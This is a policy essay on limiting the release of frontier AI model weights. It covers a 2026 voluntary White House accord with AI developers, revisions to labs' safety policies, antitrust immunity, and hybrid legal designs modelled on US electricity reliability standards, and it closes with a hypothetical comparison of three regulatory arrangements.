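The accord of September 29, 2026 is a test of what companies do when no law requires it. President Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised four things:

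- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or otherwise getting into systems it should not enter
- an internal team with enough authority to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work
- a committee of the board of directors to review the reports

The White House announced no penalties for breaking the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The text allows the steps to be made law later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this, but Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised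 never to stifle the technology's growth, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting for the board review by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

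It is too early to say whether the companies will comply. The first deadlines are easy to meet because a company can hire an auditor without changing any product, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The quality of the audits matters more. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the signatories do have reason to look for a lenient auditor.

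Even full compliance with the accord would be weak evidence that developers would keep a promise to limit the release of weights. None of the four steps limits publication, and all of them are far easier for a company than giving up a release. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, did not sign. The accord would be a better test if an auditor found a model too dangerous to publish and the company had to choose between acting on the finding and keeping its launch date.

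The accord also gives its signatories no antitrust protection. Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", a remark that plaintiffs could quote in an antitrust suit. The antitrust risk is small while each company only audits itself, but it would rise if the signatories added a joint limit on releasing weights. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His presence might reassure the companies about the current FTC, but it would not bind a court or a private plaintiff.

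### Companies that revised their own commitments

Anthropic's safety policy is better evidence of how a promise holds up under competition, because the company had staked much of its reputation on it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but in 2026 it narrowed that commitment. The company would now delay a potentially catastrophic system only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Foxxelabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*, a second-hand summary.

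Foxxelabs treats Anthropic's policy change as a retreat under competitive pressure. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic was being candid about how little it could achieve by pausing while others continued. Either way, rivals cannot count on Anthropic to stop once they have caught up, and the company can revise the policy again.

Other developers have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. Meta had made no binding commitment on releasing weights, and its position has shifted. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.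 By August 2026, the company was again planning to release the weights of a newer model.

An exception for rivals' actions does less harm in a policy on releasing weights than in one on developing models, because withholding a model achieves little once an equivalent is public. The exception causes problems when a company uses it merely because it expects a rival to publish, or because it decides that a somewhat weaker public model is close enough. An industry agreement could let its outside tester judge whether a public model is equivalent. With antitrust immunity, the agreement would also replace a policy that managers can rewrite with a contract that other companies can enforce.

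### Whether an agreement can outlast a hostile government

An agreement works well even if the government loses interest in limiting releases. Its members can still pay the tester, watch one another and enforce penalties by contract, as long as their antitrust immunity has not expired. A mandate would weaken because nobody would staff the licensing office or bring cases, though developers would still have to worry that the next administration might enforce it.

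A change of government could also threaten an agreement. A president who wanted American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones might see an agreement to withhold them as sabotage. If the agreement had no immunity, the Justice Department could sue at once. Officials could end an agreement made under section 708, and they would still have ways to attack one covered by Latta's amendment or the Schiff–Banks bill. The government could also leave the agreement in place but favour companies that publish their weights when awarding contracts.

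A government lawsuit would damage the members' confidence in one another well before a judge ruled, even if they went on to win. A member that had always wanted to publish its weights would have a good excuse to leave.

An antitrust-immune agreement therefore needs the government's continued tolerance, but not its active help. A statutory mandate needs active help to work well, but a hostile president can't repeal it alone. A developer that breaks it also takes a legal risk that may outlast the president's term. That risk deters large companies with assets to lose, but it would do less to deter a startup that expected to be sold or bankrupt within five years.

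## Designs that combine law and agreement

Congress could give both officials and developers a role in limiting releases. It could grant an agreement antitrust immunity only after an agency approves it. It could let developers draft a release threshold and have an agency impose it on everyone. Or it could grant immunity until a date set in the statute, when a mandate would replace the agreement.

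### A pact that needs approval

An approved pact would work in five steps:

1. Developers send an agency a draft that names the members, the threshold, the tester, the penalties and the end date.
2. The agency publishes the draft, minus any dangerous details, and asks the Justice Department and the FTC how it would affect competition.
3. The agency approves the draft, rejects it or asks for changes. Members have no antitrust protection until it approves.
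4. Members apply the threshold to each new model without asking again, and send the agency their test results.
5. The agency can revoke its approval if members abuse the pact or the danger passes.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act works similarly, except that the government has to initiate the agreement. If the agency examines the threshold itself and not just the paperwork, the agreement also receives something close to active supervision.

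Developers would have to make their promises specific to get approval. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or say how close it must be. An official could not approve an equally vague promise to withhold weights, because nobody could tell when it applied.

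The Transportation Department already approves agreements in this way when American and foreign airlines want to set fares and schedules together. It approved a venture between Delta and Aeromexico in 2016. In September 2025 it ordered the airlines to end the venture, largely because Mexico's government had restricted competition at Mexico City's main airport. A federal appeals court paused the order two months later. Members of a pact on weights could lose their antitrust immunity over a dispute they did not cause. Congress should therefore limit the grounds for revoking immunity and include the protection, described in the earlier outline, for models already withheld.

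An approved pact still would not bind developers that stayed out, but the government could give them reasons to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims for damages when customers misuse their models. That protection could appeal to open-weight developers, who cannot control what people do with their models. But if the certifier were lax, the victims of a dangerous release would have nobody to sue.

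### How voluntary electricity standards became law

An industry standard binds everyone only if an agency turns it into a rule. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends electricity and securities regulation as models for doing this with AI. It argues that a voluntary code is only as effective as the least compliant developer, which is especially true of model weights.

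In 1968, three years after a major blackout, American utilities formed a council to write reliability standards for the power grid. It later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), compliance depended on peer pressure and self-interest. By February 1999, NERC had agreed with much of the industry on the text of a law to make the standards binding. Several bills in Congress included that text, but none passed.

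On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had directly contributed to the blackout. Congress passed the industry's text almost word for word in August 2005, six and a half years after NERC approved it.

The 2005 law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one private organisation to write and enforce standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. A new standard goes through these steps:

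1. A team of industry specialists drafts it, and NERC invites comments.
2. Industry stakeholders vote. The draft normally needs a two-thirds majority.
3. NERC's board approves the standard and files it with FERC.
4. FERC approves it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest.
5. If FERC disapproves, it sends the standard back. FERC cannot rewrite it, but can order NERC to deal with a specific problem by a deadline.

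Once FERC approves a standard, every user, owner and operator of the main grid has to comply, including companies that voted against it. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day. NERC can impose a penalty after offering a hearing, and the company then has 30 days to ask FERC for a review. Under the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014), the penalty stays in effect during the review unless FERC suspends it. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million.

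Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout and several earlier ones. No such contact has caused a cascading outage in the two decades since. First and Faugust, both FERC lawyers, acknowledge that this may be luck.

### What goes wrong with industry drafting

NERC said in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the changes FERC had ordered to the first set of standards.

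NERC responded much more slowly to cold weather. After a cold spell disrupted the grid in the Southwest in 2011, it began work on a standard, but dropped it when a committee ranked extreme weather as a low priority. In February 2021, a winter storm led to the largest controlled power cuts in American history and hundreds of deaths, mostly in Texas. NERC sent FERC its first cold weather standards that June.

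Voting causes some of the delay because the companies that vote also have to pay for the changes. A recent standard for equipment such as solar and wind generators failed several ballots in a dispute over exemptions for existing equipment. If six AI developers voted on a release threshold by the same two-thirds rule, three that wanted to publish their weights could block it. Since 2011, NERC's board has been able to step in when the vote does not produce a standard that FERC has ordered, but it did not use this power until 2024.

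*When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* discusses a long dispute over how precisely FERC can tell NERC what to change, which arose because FERC cannot rewrite standards itself. FERC usually approves an imperfect standard and orders improvements at the same time. In the first round, in 2007, it approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposals and ordered changes to 56 of those 83. This works for the grid, where a weak standard is generally better than none and NERC can strengthen it later. But a weak threshold for model weights would allow releases that strengthening the threshold later could not undo.

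Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, think NERC is failing to adapt to a grid that runs increasingly on renewable power. They argue that self-regulation was adequate when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the industry. AI developers compete with one another, so they have more reason than those monopolies did to write a standard that hurts a rival. The electricity law has a useful safeguard against this. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to it about a standard's effect on competition.

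Most brokerages that deal with the public have to join FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself, whereas FERC has to send an electricity standard back to the body that proposed it. However, a rule that FINRA proposes can take effect without the SEC's approval if the SEC misses its final deadline, while an electricity standard always needs FERC's approval. A law on model weights should let the supervising agency amend the industry's rules and should require its approval before they take effect, at least for any change that would let developers publish more.

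### Adapting the electricity model to weights

Congress would name the harm to prevent and certify a standards body with a board independent of the developers. The body would draft the tests and the threshold. An agency would approve, amend or reject them, and could write its own if the body missed a deadline. Every developer subject to US law would then have to comply.

The agency would also need to know who the developers are. NERC keeps a register of the companies that must follow its standards. The register usually lists between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, but it recently grew to more than 1,800 after FERC pushed NERC to add more wind and solar operators. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a similar register for frontier AI models. Developers would have to register a model before publishing its weights.

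A binding threshold could not be as secret as the criteria for the government's voluntary reviews. Nolan reports that under the president's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency chooses which models those reviews cover, using tests that may be classified.

This design needs less antitrust immunity than a private pact. The electricity law contains no antitrust exemption. As with any mandate, companies could lawfully petition for the rule and obey it. Developers would risk antitrust liability mainly while they drafted the standard together, and if they agreed to follow it before the agency approved it. Congress could give them narrow immunity for that period.

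### Immunity that gives way to a mandate

With a delayed mandate, Congress would settle both stages in one statute. The 18 months below are only an example.

1. Developers get immunity at once for an agreement to withhold dangerous weights.
2. They send their test results to an agency, which uses them to write a permanent rule.
3. After 18 months the immunity for new agreements ends, and every American developer needs a licence to publish weights above the threshold.
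4. If the agency has not finished its rule by then, a simple threshold written into the statute applies until it does.

The last step keeps the agency or the companies from blocking the mandate by stalling. Congress used this method for hazardous waste in 1984. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards in stages, and banned the land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard after May 8, 1990. The agency issued the last group of standards on time. The television exemption of 1990 had no such provision, and the V-chip law came more than two years after the exemption expired.

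Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI systems that improve themselves. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the company already runs a 14-day version of a speed limit internally and that Amodei wants to write a limit into law. Such a trial can show officials which rules are workable, though a company may also favor requiring everyone to follow the rules it already has.

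Under a delayed mandate, a developer outside the agreement could hurry to publish before it needed a licence. Congress could prevent this by applying the statute's simple threshold to the most dangerous models from the first day and delaying only the detailed rules. Companies would also have 18 months to lobby for a postponement. The delay might still make a bill easier to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump, who has opposed legislation, can veto their bills.

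### Talks without an exemption

Each of these designs needs a new statute. Critics of an antitrust exemption, such as Hanley and Rao, want to structure safety talks without waiting for a statute.

In its 2024 article, Brookings described a possible structure in which companies and civil society groups would develop safety standards in a supervised process, with continuing checks on compliance. The Justice Department and the FTC would state publicly that such work is allowed, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. The talks would have to avoid affecting prices, output or the intensity of competition.

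That last condition rules out a promise to withhold weights, because such a promise limits output. Developers could still agree on how to test a model with its refusals removed and how to report the result. Each developer would then decide on its own whether to release its model's weights.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticises arrangements that rely on outside monitoring alone. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. His objection applies to these talks too, since nobody could punish a developer that failed the test and published its weights anyway.

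The talks would still be useful if Congress later passed a law. NERC had decades of voluntary standards to draw on, so FERC could certify it and approve the first 83 binding standards in about 18 months. A tested method for measuring biological risk would give an AI agency a similar start.

### One dangerous model under three arrangements

Suppose Elm, an American developer, plans to publish a model's weights on day 30. On day 0, its tests show that the model, with its refusals removed, would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Fir, an American rival that has refused to sign any agreement, plans to publish an equivalent model on day 45. No foreign developer will have one until day 90.

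The table compares a licensing mandate, an agreement under the immunity statute outlined earlier, and the electricity model with the changes suggested above. It assumes that each arrangement is already in force and that its threshold covers this danger. All the dates are assumptions.

| | Mandate | Immunized pact | Adopted industry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the result | The agency, by day 2 | The tester and the other members, by day 1; the public gets a summary by day 14 | The tester and the agency, by day 1 |
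| Who decides | An official, after government tests | The tester, under the members' contract | An official, after the tester reports |
| How soon | Day 40; Elm cannot publish before then | Day 10; the contract stops Elm until then | Day 15; Elm cannot publish before then |
| What stops Fir | It needs a licence too | Nothing in the pact | The same standard binds it |
| Who can appeal | Elm or Fir, to a court | Elm, through any procedure in the contract | Elm or Fir, to the agency and then a court |
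| First open release | Day 90 | Day 45 | Day 90 |

Without any restraint, Elm's model would be public on day 30. The pact therefore gains 15 days, and the other two arrangements gain 60. The pact might encourage Fir to publish, because Fir would learn from the public summary that a competitor was holding back. Officials could try to stop Fir with an export order like the June 2026 directive, but the legal basis would be uncertain. Once Fir published, Elm's duty to withhold would end, since the same help would be freely available.

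An agency-approved pact would have the same result as the immunized pact, because the agency's approval would not bind Fir. A delayed mandate would stop Fir only if the mandate's licence requirement, or an early ban on the most dangerous models, had already taken effect.

In this example, the adopted standard gains no more time than the mandate. It would be faster if Elm's first test had been wrong, because Elm would then get permission to publish on day 15 instead of day 40. That difference comes only from the assumption that a specialist tester works faster than a government office, and an agency with enough staff could work as fast.

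If Fir were a Chinese company, all three arrangements would gain the same 15 days.

The result also changes if the danger is new and the official standard does not cover it yet. At NERC's average pace, a new standard would take about 660 days, but Fir would publish on day 45. Members of a pact could add the danger to their own threshold within days, but Fir would still be free to publish. The agency would need the power to bind everyone temporarily while the standards body wrote the new standard.

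Congress created a power of this kind for the electricity system in 2015. When the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order protective measures immediately. Those orders lapse after 15 days unless the Secretary renews them. An order on model weights should instead last until the agency has adopted or rejected a permanent standard, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's problem with missed renewals.
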